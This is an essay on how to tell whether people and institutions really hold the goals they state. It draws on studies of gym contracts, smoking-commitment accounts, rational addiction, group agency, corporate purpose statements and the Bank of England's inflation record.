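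Sheeran and Webb's review helps somewhat to choose between these explanations. Many inclined abstainers seem to have real goals but pursue them badly. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when they had something else to attend to. People who record their progress are more likely to succeed, yet few dieters write down what they eat. Old habits, worry and tempting alternatives also get in the way. Some of these failures, such as forgetting, involve no weakness of will.

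Other findings fit insincerity or mistake at least as well. Intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than those based on a person's own view of what the action will achieve. Some people may be telling researchers what others want to hear, although a sincere but half-hearted goal would produce the same result. People also become less likely to act on an intention tied to their identity when others notice it, apparently because they already feel like the kind of person they meant to become.

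The best sign that somebody will act on an intention is that it stays the same over time, which is a better guide than how certain she says she is. An interpreter can easily check this by asking her again later. But it also means that some of the measured gap between intentions and actions may come from people changing their minds for good reasons, rather than failing to do what they intended.

### Paying not to go to the gym

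When people spend money on a goal but don't act on it, insincerity is a less likely explanation. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier used electronic records of each visit to follow 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. They focused on 866 members on monthly contracts costing at least 70 dollars. In their first six months, these members paid an average of 75.26 dollars and visited 4.36 times a month, or 17.27 dollars a visit. They could have paid 12 dollars for a single visit or 100 dollars for a ten-visit pass.

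Four fifths of these members would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. The average loss over a whole membership was about 600 dollars. On average, more than two full months also passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of 187 dollars, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the gym members they studied overestimated their future self-control or efficiency. They did not ask these members what they had expected, but they interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. Those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the average in the club records. At another gym, where the plans and visits come from the same people, new members planned to come three times a week but averaged two visits in their first week and about one a week by the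 end of the second month.

A gym member who expects to come 9.5 times a month can reasonably choose the monthly contract, because she expects to pay about 8 dollars a visit. Her choice is coherent, but she is mistaken about how often she will go. Whether it is irrational for her to stay at home later depends on whether she still wants to exercise, which she may not if she has found that she hates the treadmill.

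DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several other explanations. A salesman may have pressed people to join, and some people dislike paying at the door. Members may also have known they would be tempted to stay at home, and chosen to pay too much per visit because the monthly fee made each extra visit free and so encouraged them to go more often. This could explain why they chose the contract, but not why they kept paying for months after their last visit.

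Gym members are a difficult case for anyone who identifies goals with revealed preferences, because their contracts and their visits suggest different goals. An economist who saw only the contracts would conclude that members wanted to exercise about twice a week, while one who saw only the visits would conclude that they wanted to exercise about once a week. Neither record shows which choice was the error, and both would fit someone who wants to be a member but seldom wants to go.

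### Why someone would pay to be bound

Some people go further and arrange to lose money if they fail to reach their goal. To see why this is better evidence of a goal than an ordinary purchase, suppose that stopping smoking would cause a man 30 units of discomfort this month and bring him benefits worth 50 units in later months. Suppose also that he gives too much weight to the present, always counting anything after the current month at half its value.

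If the smoker considers stopping today, the benefits count for 25 and the discomfort for 30, so he smokes. If he considers stopping next month, both are in the future and count for half, which makes the benefits 25 and the discomfort 15, so he plans to stop then. When next month arrives, the values are the same as they are today, and he smokes again. A deposit of more than 5 that he would lose by smoking would be enough to make him stop, though other smokers would have no use for one.

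| Smoker | Value of stopping today | Value, seen from today, of stopping next month | Does a deposit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of 50, and later months count in full | 20 | 20 | No, because he stops without it |
| Benefits of 50, but later months count for half | −5 | 10 | Yes |
| Benefits of only 20, and later months count in full | −10 | −10 | No, because he prefers to smoke |

If a smoker understands and signs a contract under which he loses his own money if he smokes, he probably wants to stop and expects to be tempted. He would have no reason to risk the money if his talk of stopping were idle or if he had a settled preference for smoking.

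Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested demand for a contract of this kind on Mindanao in the Philippines. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street, surveyed them briefly, and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a special savings account. For six months, customers could deposit money but not withdraw it, and the account paid no interest. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

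Eighty-three people, or 11 per cent, signed. They were more likely than those who refused to have told the bank that they wanted to stop now (29 per cent compared with 16 per cent) and that they would stop within six months (74 per cent compared with 48 per cent). The bank asked these questions before it mentioned the account, so the smokers were not trying to justify having signed.

Smokers could sign up with as little as 50 pesos, about a dollar, and most began with exactly that. Most probably did not sign just to get away from a persistent salesman, since four fifths made further deposits and the average account reached about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and equal to six months' spending on cigarettes. More than 90 per cent of the customers staff asked knew that they would lose the money if they failed. Weekly visits from a bank employee who collected deposits may have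 put pressure on customers, though they could end the visits by missing three deposits in a row. Far fewer people signed up when the bank did not offer these visits.

About two thirds of the people who signed failed the test. If signing is good evidence that they wanted to stop, most of them had a real goal and did not achieve it. Overconfidence, as well as temptation, may have contributed to their failure. Those who failed had made about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so some may have given up early and kept their losses small. Several told interviewers that they had cut down without stopping completely.

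The contract did help some people. In a surprise test a year after the offer, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3 and 6 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the comparison group passed, depending on the assumptions made about people the bank could not test. Karlan disclosed that he was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online, but the bank assigned the offer at random and tested for nicotine, so the result does not depend on what he or the smokers said.

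Refusing the contract is much weaker evidence of what a smoker wants than signing it. About seven eighths of the smokers who said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives turned it down. They may have distrusted the bank, been short of money, or thought they could stop without help. In the largest round of the experiment, 18 per cent of those who refused and later took the surprise test passed it, against 14 per cent of the comparison group. If refusing had meant they didn't want to stop, we would expect them to have done worse.

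### Rational addiction

Many economists would explain the smokers who never stop without supposing that they fail at anything. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of rational addiction, in which an addict foresees what each cigarette will do to her and chooses the pattern of smoking that is best for her over her whole life. Past smoking builds up a stock, which partly wears off each month:

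next month's stock = (1 − δ) × this month's stock + cigarettes smoked this month,

where δ is the share that wears off. A larger stock makes her worse off overall, because it harms her health and dulls the pleasure of smoking. It also makes one more cigarette worth more to her, because going without is now harder.

Suppose a smoker smokes 300 cigarettes a month and half of her stock of past smoking wears off each month, so that the stock settles at 600. If she stops, it falls to 300 after a month, then to 150 and 75, and she craves cigarettes for much of that time. She may correctly judge that she would be happier if she had never started, and also that stopping now is not worth the misery. When she says "I wish I didn't smoke", she is sincerely expressing a wish, and on this theory an observer who takes it for a goal is mistaken.

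Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that if the government announces a cigarette tax for next year, a rational addict will cut down now, because a heavier habit will be more expensive to keep up later. Working with Michael Grossman, they found signs of such foresight in American cigarette sales. But a smoker who gives too much weight to the present can also look ahead, so this evidence does not show that addicts are free of self-control problems. Smokers' demand for commitment is more revealing because, as Giné and colleagues point out, standard models such as Becker and Murphy's predict that nobody will want to restrict her own future choices. A rational addict who plans to stop will do so anyway, and locking up her savings without interest can only leave her worse off. The theory may be right about some smokers, but it does not fit the 83 who signed.

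### Caplan's threat

The economist Bryan Caplan extended this way of thinking to mental illness. He drew on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who had argued since the 1960s that mental illness is a myth and that psychiatrists use the term for behaviour other people disapprove of. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), Caplan restated this idea using the economist's distinction between preferences and constraints. A man with paralysed legs faces a constraint, because he cannot walk however much he wants to. Caplan argued that a heavy drinker has an extreme preference, because he can stop but would rather drink than keep his job or marriage. He thought that most of what psychiatrists diagnose consists of extreme preferences like this.

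Caplan's test for whether a person is unable to change his behaviour is to imagine holding a gun to his head. If the threat would change what he does, Caplan concludes that he could already have done otherwise and preferred not to. Most drinkers would put the glass down under such a threat, whereas a person with paralysed legs still couldn't walk. Less dramatic incentives work too, since addicts often cut down when prices rise or when a clinic rewards them for staying clean. Caplan considers the drinker's promises and apologies insincere. When his family and employer condemn what he prefers, he benefits from saying that he wants to change and can't.

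Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in 2015 and again in 2020. One of his objections is that the test does not distinguish mental illness from physical illness, because a threat would also change how people behave when they have many physical illnesses. Someone in bed with flu could get up and go to work if her life depended on it, but it would be odd to conclude that she is not ill and just has a strong preference for staying in bed. Flu makes working much more unpleasant without making it impossible, and depression may do the same.

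Caplan could accept that flu changes what a person prefers to do and still insist that she is choosing. But his conclusion would then be much less striking, because we could call depression a preference and still consider it an illness that doctors should treat.

Alexander also objects that Caplan's notion of preference doesn't distinguish people's goals from their urges. Someone with an itchy rash has an urge to scratch it and the goal of letting it heal. If he scratches, he has in some sense preferred to, but it would be misleading to say that he wanted the rash to get worse. Alexander thinks addiction is often like this. This distinction is close to the one between acting on a goal and acting against it from weakness of will, so it needs the same kind of evidence. As Caplan would point out, a desire isn't a mere urge just because the person later disowns it.

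The threat cannot provide this evidence. Suppose two men each get 10 from drinking tonight. The first will suffer a loss of 15 tomorrow, but counts it as only 7.5 because it is not immediate. The second will suffer a loss of 5 and counts it in full. Both drink, and both would stop if threatened with a loss of 100. Caplan's test therefore gives the same result for both, although the first man is neglecting something he cares about more than drinking and the second is getting what he wants.

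The test does detect inability, and someone who could not have acted otherwise was not weak-willed either. But Austin's diner, who calmly took two portions of dessert, would surely have taken one at gunpoint. Caplan is right that responding to a threat rules out inability, but wrong to infer that only an unusual preference remains, since the person may still be weak-willed.

He also applied his account to delusions, where it is harder to defend. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours have poisoned the tap water, and spends 40 a week on bottled water. A gunman could make him drink from the tap by changing what was at stake, but the man would drink in terror, still believing the water was poisoned. He is instrumentally rational, because avoiding poison is an ordinary goal and buying bottled water is a sensible way to achieve it. The problem is in his beliefs, and a distinction between preferences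 and constraints leaves beliefs out.

For drinkers and smokers, better evidence comes from what they do when nobody is threatening them. Some alcoholics ask their doctors for disulfiram, a drug that makes them violently ill if they drink. Caplan's explanation, that they want to placate their families, fits some of them, particularly those whose wives watch them swallow the tablet. It fits less well if a man lives alone and collects the prescription himself. Similarly, the prospect of losing a deposit led some smokers on Mindanao to stop, so by Caplan's test they had been able to stop all along. But they had themselves agreed to put the money at risk, and had kept adding to it.

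## Whether institutions have the aims they publish

When a smoker signs a contract to stop, we can ask whether he means it. A company's statement of purpose is harder to assess, because the chief executive may mean every word while the directors have never discussed it and the sales staff are working towards something else. Some philosophers think that only a company's members have aims, in which case the company itself cannot fall short of one.

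### Groups as agents

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have goals of their own. They start from a small robot that moves about a table and sets upright any cylinder it finds lying on its side. On their account the robot is an agent because it has

- states that represent how things are,
- states that specify how things should be, and
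- the capacity to act on its surroundings when the two do not match.

A group agent is a collective whose organisation lets it meet the same conditions. It need not be conscious. A company's board can meet them by recording its judgements about the market, adopting a budget and replacing a manager who overspends. A crowd leaving a football ground cannot, even if everyone in it wants to get home, because it has no procedure for forming a view or correcting its behaviour.

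Agents also need fairly consistent attitudes, and a group can lack them even when all its members are consistent. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a flood barrier if and only if the risk of flooding is serious and the barrier would work.

| Director | Is the risk serious? | Would the barrier work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
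| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers follow from the agreed rule. But if the board settles all three questions by majority vote, it concludes that the risk is serious, that a barrier would work, and that it should not buy one. A board that aims to protect its factory would then reject a barrier that, by its own judgements and the agreed rule, it should buy.

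List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of votes, treats all members alike, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants consistency has to relax one of these requirements, and List and Pettit favour relaxing the last. For example, the board could vote on the risk and the barrier, and let those two answers decide the purchase. It would then buy the barrier, although two of its three directors oppose buying it.

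An insurer therefore can't predict what this company will do just by counting the directors who favour the purchase. A board whose directors held the same opinions but voted only on whether to buy would refuse. List and Pettit think this is a good reason to treat the board as an agent with judgements of its own.

### The view that only members have goals

Opponents reply that directors who understand the voting procedure can exploit it. Boyd thinks the barrier is useless. If he foresees that the board will buy it, he can vote "no" on whether the risk is serious, even though he believes it is. Two directors have then voted against that premise, so the board doesn't buy the barrier. The minutes record that the company considers the flood risk minor, when two of its three directors think it serious. Boyd's aim explains that entry, and it would be a mistake to look for the board's reasons.

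*Accounting for groups* supports this reply with evidence from a powerful international regulatory board. The board departed from each of List and Pettit's requirements, and the conduct of individual members explained each departure. The paper also casts doubt on whether real groups follow the requirements or ought to.

This is a good argument for looking inside a group, but a weaker one for denying that the group has aims or judgements. The company will act on its minutes whatever Boyd's motives were, and may cut its insurance as a result. A shareholder who later loses money can complain that the board had no grounds for its view. A person's goals also depend on processes inside her, and we don't usually conclude that she has no goals. To be tested for instrumental rationality, a group needs only to adopt an aim through some recognised procedure, form judgements about how to achieve it,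 and be able to correct what it does.

Many institutions meet this standard only in part. Understanding Society's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* points out that a government facing a crisis assembles its beliefs from intelligence, military and trade specialists who see the world differently. An organisation may well do two things even though one undercuts the other, because different officers chose them, whereas a person usually avoids this when she knows about the conflict. If nobody has the job of reconciling the two, it may be more useful to ask whether each department acted sensibly than whether the whole organisation did.

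### Official and operative goals

Even a well-organised group may pursue something other than its published aim. In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals, which its leaders set out in charters, annual reports and speeches, from its operative goals, which it pursues through its actual operating policies. A company may officially seek profit, for example, but its managers must choose between quick profits at high risk and steadier ones, or between making a few good products and many cheap ones. Perrow thought those choices reveal what the company is trying to do.

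Perrow's main example was the American voluntary hospital, a private nonprofit whose official goal is to care for the sick. He argued that a hospital's operative goals depend on who controls it, which depends in turn on which task is hardest at the time. A new hospital needs money and public acceptance, so the trustees who can supply these tend to run it, and they may favour charity care and cautious spending. As medicine becomes more technical, the hospital comes to depend on its doctors, who may give priority to high technical standards and facilities for their private patients. Once the hospital is large and complicated, someone has to coordinate everyone else, and administrators who gain power this way tend to care about budgets and efficiency.

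Perrow expected American hospitals to move in this last direction, and *The Social Control of Organizations in the Health Care Area* (1976) cites his view that administrators had gained power at physicians' expense. By 1971–72 hospitals accounted for 39 per cent of American health spending, more than double their earlier share.

An operative goal can be compatible with the official one. Doctors who insist on better operating theatres and administrators who insist on a balanced budget can both say, perhaps rightly, that they are caring for the sick. The official goal is too vague to decide between them, so the people in power decide what it means in practice. In other cases an operative goal undermines an official one, as in the hospitals Perrow mentions that officially trained young doctors but used them as cheap labour.

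By the time Connolly, Conlon and Deutsch reviewed the subject in *Organizational Effectiveness*, researchers had come to regard reliance on official statements as naive. But inferring operative goals from behaviour is also difficult, as Connolly and colleagues illustrate with a furnace and a thermostat. An observer might conclude that the system is meant to burn as little fuel as possible without letting the house get too cold, but could equally conclude that it is meant to burn as much as possible without letting the house get too hot. Further observation would not show which purpose is the right one, and if two people did the work by hand, they might sincerely describe its purpose differently.

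Perrow's method is still better than Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, because Perrow looked at the policies people had chosen and not just at results. But someone also has to interpret those policies. To learn whether a hospital's doctors want new equipment to help their patients or to raise their own incomes, we would look for a treatment that is good for patients but pays badly, and see whether the doctors press for that too.

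### Talk that replaces action

Some organisations may do better by not pursuing the aims they publish. Brunsson points out in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* that organisations need support from people who want incompatible things. Voters ask a city government for more services and lower taxes. The government can't provide both, but its members can speak in favour of one, pass a resolution in favour of the other, and then spend the money on something else. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy and thinks it helps organisations survive.

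He describes a Swedish city that had money for only one of the many large building projects its voters wanted. Before an election the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later left it out and included four other projects. In the following year the city completed only one of those, a new town hall.

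On Brunsson's explanation, the politicians may have wanted a school, because a group can be inconsistent even if none of its members are. One party may sincerely promise a school while another sincerely argues for the town hall, and a compromise between them may please neither. The politicians may also have planned badly or found that the school cost more than they had thought. But the school lost its place so soon after the election that the timing counts against these more charitable explanations.

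Brunsson's theory also implies that publishing an aim can make an organisation less likely to act on it, if the talk satisfies the people who wanted action. A mission statement is therefore not always even slight evidence of what an organisation will do. Brunsson suggests that this is why a liberal government carried out Sweden's most extensive nationalisation of industry, after 44 years of socialist governments. How often talk replaces action is an empirical question, and the Swedish municipalities he studied are a small and unusually political sample.

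### Goals that come after the action

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argues that organisations mostly act from routine and find reasons later. A factory starts production each morning because its workers came in expecting to make things, on machines the founders bought for that purpose, and not because somebody noticed a problem that production would solve. Organisations also advertise, draw up budgets and hold annual picnics without any particular need. Because people think actions ought to have reasons, managers then describe a problem the routine solves or an opportunity it takes.

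If this is right, the goals in a company's annual report may be poor evidence of why it did anything. But a routine can serve a goal that nobody thinks about while following it. A woman who takes the same train every morning is trying to get to work, although she has stopped thinking about it. We can see her goal when the line closes and she looks for a bus. Likewise, we can learn more about an organisation from what its managers do when a routine stops working than from the reasons they give while it works.

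Starbuck's main case is Facit, a Swedish company whose managers did badly on this point. Facit made typewriters, office furniture and mechanical calculators, and its top managers regarded the calculators as central to the business. By 1970 it employed 14,000 people and made better mechanical calculators at lower cost than anyone else. Then customers switched to electronic ones. The managers had expected a slow change because they relied on information from people who bought mechanical calculators and liked them. During two years of losses, they closed the typewriter and furniture factories to protect the calculator factories. New owners found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could make, and demand for furniture at least twice. The company recovered in less than a year.

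Starbuck's details suggest that Facit's managers had an ordinary goal but badly mistaken beliefs, largely because of their own procedures. They did not know that their sales staff were turning away orders for typewriters, and their routines for gathering information could not have revealed the customers they had already lost. An observer who inferred goals from conduct might wrongly conclude that Facit wanted to make mechanical calculators even at a loss.

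### How institutions lose their aims

An institution may also begin by pursuing its published aim and gradually stop, with no change in its rules. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024), in *How institutions decay*, explain this with goal framing, a psychological theory that people see a situation mainly in terms of what feels good now, what they stand to gain, or what they ought to do. The last of these motives is the weakest and needs constant support from other people's behaviour. A nurse who sees colleagues cutting corners is more likely to think about getting home early, and if she cuts corners too, she influences the next nurse.

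Herzog and colleagues describe several ways the decay can start. Staff may stop believing in the aim. At a small marketing company, employees had worked long hours without extra pay for a chief executive who spoke of equality and family. When he expanded the business from 300 projects a year to 770, they decided he was greedy, and then read hypocrisy into almost everything he did. Staff may also keep believing in the aim but run out of energy for it, as volunteers did at a centre for victims of sexual assault that gave them too little support. Or rewards may draw their attention away from the aim. At the energy company Enron, pay and promotion depended so heavily on reported earnings that employees recorded profits before they had made them.

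Herzog and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't show how common such decay is or rule out other causes. They do show that whether an institution has a given aim can change from one year to the next while its charter stays the same.

The case of Rochdale, a Dutch housing corporation, clearly shows the difference between an institution's aim and its leader's. Its director had it buy him a Maserati for 160,000 euros. A court sent him to prison for fraud, money laundering and corruption, which makes sense only if the money was meant for something else. Rochdale's aim had not changed, although his supervisors had failed to enforce it. Someone who judged only by spending might wrongly infer that buying such cars was one of Rochdale's aims.

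### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 1997 statement had put the duty to stockholders first. In the new one, 181 chief executives declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They also acknowledged that each company "serves its own corporate purpose" (text reproduced in The Lipton Archive, *Business Roundtable Embraces Stakeholder Corporate Governance*, 2019).

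Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, asked the companies that had signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said that it had not gone to the board for approval. Boards normally approve major decisions, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives had not regarded this as one. In The Wall Street Journal (2020), they acknowledged that only about 30% of the signatories had replied, but saw no reason to think the others were more likely to have consulted their boards.

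The Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, disputed this inference, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* (2020). A chief executive who believed that her company already served all these groups would have had nothing new to put to her board. The State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), which attacks the statement on behalf of shareholders, concludes from the same 47 replies that chief executives made a drastic commitment without authority. The lack of board approval is about equally consistent with the statement being an empty gesture, a description of existing practice or an abuse of power. It does show that the statement was not yet an aim of most of these companies in List and Pettit's sense, because the board, which decides for the company, had not adopted it.

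For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies among the signatories, covering the two years after the statement.

| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Governance guidelines | 105 companies amended them; 9 of these changed the wording on purpose, and 57 kept a commitment to shareholders alone |
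| Shareholder proposals about carrying out the statement | 26 companies received 42 proposals and opposed all of them |
| Bylaws | One company's bylaws directed the board to consider its employees' interests |
| Directors' pay | Companies commonly paid directors partly in shares, and none tied their pay to the welfare of other groups |

Most of the companies that received proposals argued in their defence that they already did what the statement described. Apple's lawyers told the regulator that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, argued that there was "virtually no difference" between its principles and the statement's.

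If the defence is true, the absence of change is not evidence of insincerity, because a company that already has an aim needn't alter its conduct when it publishes that aim. Bebchuk and Tallarita's documents can't settle whether the defence is true, since they mostly show how companies describe their duties and not how they treat their staff. But the Roundtable's president wrote publicly in 2020 that the signatories had "overturned" the old policy, which is hard to reconcile with the defence. Newspaper readers were told of a great change while the regulator was told there had been none, as Brunsson would expect.

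In their letters, several boards also argued that they served shareholders *by* looking after customers and staff. JPMorgan's lawyers added that directors may consider other groups as long as their interests do not conflict with those of shareholders. These statements suggest that the companies still aimed at profit, the default goal of a firm, and treated employees' welfare as a means to it. A company that valued its employees' welfare for its own sake would act the same way until it had to choose between them and its shareholders.

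Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, accept that the statement left shareholders first. Nearly 70 per cent of the public American signatories are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to act for shareholders, so the wording of their guidelines partly reflects the law. But Dammann and Lawrence deny that the statement was empty. Signatories scored better than other companies in 2019 for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and their scores for employees and communities later improved. They were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

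So here, unlike in the Swedish city, talk did not replace action. But this does not show that signing changed how companies behaved. Companies that already treated their staff well may have been more willing to sign, as the signatories' defence implies. The scores also depend largely on what companies disclose, and those inclined to publish statements may also be more inclined to publish favourable figures.

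The signatories had promised to protect the environment and foster diversity. Between December 2024 and January 2025, when Republican politicians were attacking such policies, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase all left an international alliance of banks that had pledged to reach net-zero emissions. Target, another signatory, ended its diversity goals that January. The banks said they would keep working on their own climate plans, and a company can care about an aim without being willing to fight a government over it. Still, these companies gave way when the aims met political opposition, and nothing in the statement prevented them from doing so.

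### The Bank of England's inflation target

The claim that the Bank of England has the aim it publishes looks much weaker if we judge it by results. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep prices stable, which the government defines each year as inflation of 2 per cent. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1 per cent.

The Bank's main tool is Bank Rate, the interest rate it pays to commercial banks. Raising it makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and firms find it harder to put up prices. Most of the effect takes a year or more, so the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee have to act on a forecast. An observer can use these forecasts to see what the committee believed when it set the rate.

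| Date of forecast | What the Bank expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Between 2 and 3% at the end of 2021 | 5.4% in December 2021 |
| August 2021 | About 4% at the end of 2021 | 5.4% in December 2021 |
| November 2021 | A peak of about 5% in April 2022 | 9.0% in April 2022 |
| February 2022 | A peak of about 7.25% in April 2022 | 9.0% in April 2022, and still rising |
| August 2022 | A peak of just over 13% in late 2022 | A peak of 11.1% in October 2022 |

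In the spring of 2021 Bank Rate was 0.1 per cent, and the committee expected inflation to rise only slightly above the target and then fall back. Given that belief, leaving the rate alone suited the aim. The government also accepts in its instructions that inflation will sometimes move away from the target after a shock, and that forcing it back at once could do needless damage to the economy.

The committee's hardest decision to defend was its vote in November 2021, by seven to two, to wait before raising Bank Rate. By then it expected inflation of about 5 per cent, and its forecast of a return to around 2 per cent assumed that the rate would rise. But the government had just stopped paying the wages of furloughed workers, and most members wanted to see whether unemployment would jump. The committee raised the rate six weeks later. As with Raz's examples of people who put things off, the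 delay was incoherent only if the members believed they had to act at once, and their stated reasons suggest they did not believe this.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised its interest rate at fourteen meetings in a row from December 2021 to August 2023, to 5.25 per cent. In November 2022 it raised the rate by three quarters of a point on the same day that it forecast a long recession. If it had cared little about its inflation target, we would expect it to have raised the rate reluctantly and stopped when this began to hurt the economy. It had no reason to accept this harm unless it wanted inflation to fall.

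A sceptic could answer that the early forecasts were a way of avoiding unpleasant decisions. People tend to believe what spares them trouble, and not everyone at the Bank believed the forecasts. Andy Haldane, its chief economist, warned about inflation early in 2021. In May he voted to cut back the Bank's purchases of government bonds, which were holding interest rates down, but the other eight members outvoted him. A House of Lords committee later suggested that the Bank had too little diversity of opinion to challenge its own forecasts.

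Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in a report published in April 2024. He found that its accuracy had worsened after the pandemic, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had made similar errors. The outside forecasters' errors count against the sceptic, because those forecasters had no unpleasant decision to avoid, although some may have followed the Bank. The Bank's August 2022 forecast also counts against the sceptic, because it was too high. The government capped energy bills a month later, which the Bank could not have assumed.

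Bernanke found serious faults at the Bank. Its software was out of date, its main economic model had significant shortcomings, and its staff made up for them with a series of small adjustments that could hide the need for a larger rethink. This resembles Facit, where routines that had worked for years kept managers from seeing how much had changed. The Bank pursued its aim badly by neglecting its tools for so long, but this is poor evidence that it had a different aim, especially since it had commissioned the review itself and undertook to act on all the recommendations.

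Mistaken belief therefore explains most of what went wrong. The evidence for weak commitment comes from a few months in 2021, and a wrong forecast explains the decisions made then nearly as well. Rising energy prices had caused much of the inflation, and their later fall caused much of its decline, so the return to 2 per cent in May 2024 is only modest evidence of the committee's success.

### What makes a published aim credible

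Dammann and Lawrence offer a way to judge when to believe a published aim. They treat signing the Roundtable's statement as a signal that is riskier to send insincerely, because an insincere signatory is more likely to be exposed later. Suppose signing brings a company good publicity worth 3 units. A sincere chief executive has a 10 per cent chance of later being exposed for acting against the statement, and an insincere one has a 50 per cent chance.

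| Cost of exposure | Expected cost if sincere | Expected cost if insincere | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | Both |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | Only the sincere |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | Neither |

The signature is informative only if the loss from exposure is between 6 and 30. Below that range everyone signs, and above it even sincere people don't.

The argument also assumes that people can recognise a breach, which depends on how definite the aim is. Inflation of 11.1 per cent is clearly far from the Bank's 2 per cent target, and the Office for National Statistics, not the Bank, measures it. The promise to invest in employees that Amazon's chief executive signed is less definite. Amazon announced about 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, which critics may see as a breach, but it could reply that it still pays and trains the people it keeps. The promise gives no way to decide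 who is right.

Whether an institution ranks its aims also matters. The 1998 Act requires the Bank to support growth and employment, subject to keeping prices stable, so the committee can't excuse high inflation by saying it preferred more jobs. The Roundtable's statement lists several groups without ranking them, so a chief executive can justify almost any decision afterwards by naming a group it helps.

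Punishment seems to matter less than one might expect. When inflation is more than a percentage point from the target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee is doing about it. Andrew Bailey wrote many such letters from September 2021 and kept his job. But a public explanation has to include a forecast and a plan, and three months later anyone can compare them with what happened.

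A definite target is subject to Campbell's law, which Herzog and colleagues cite: the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will distort both the number and the activity it measures. A hospital whose managers must cut waiting times may reclassify patients instead of treating them. The Bank is fairly safe from this because it does not produce the inflation figures, but most institutions report their own results.

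For institutions without such a target, what they reward often reveals more about their aims than what they publish. Herzog and colleagues describe a study in which Dutch auditors, all working under the same professional standards, decided whether to accept hypothetical new clients. Auditors whose firms promoted people for bringing in revenue were more likely to breach the standards by accepting risky clients than auditors whose firms promoted by seniority.
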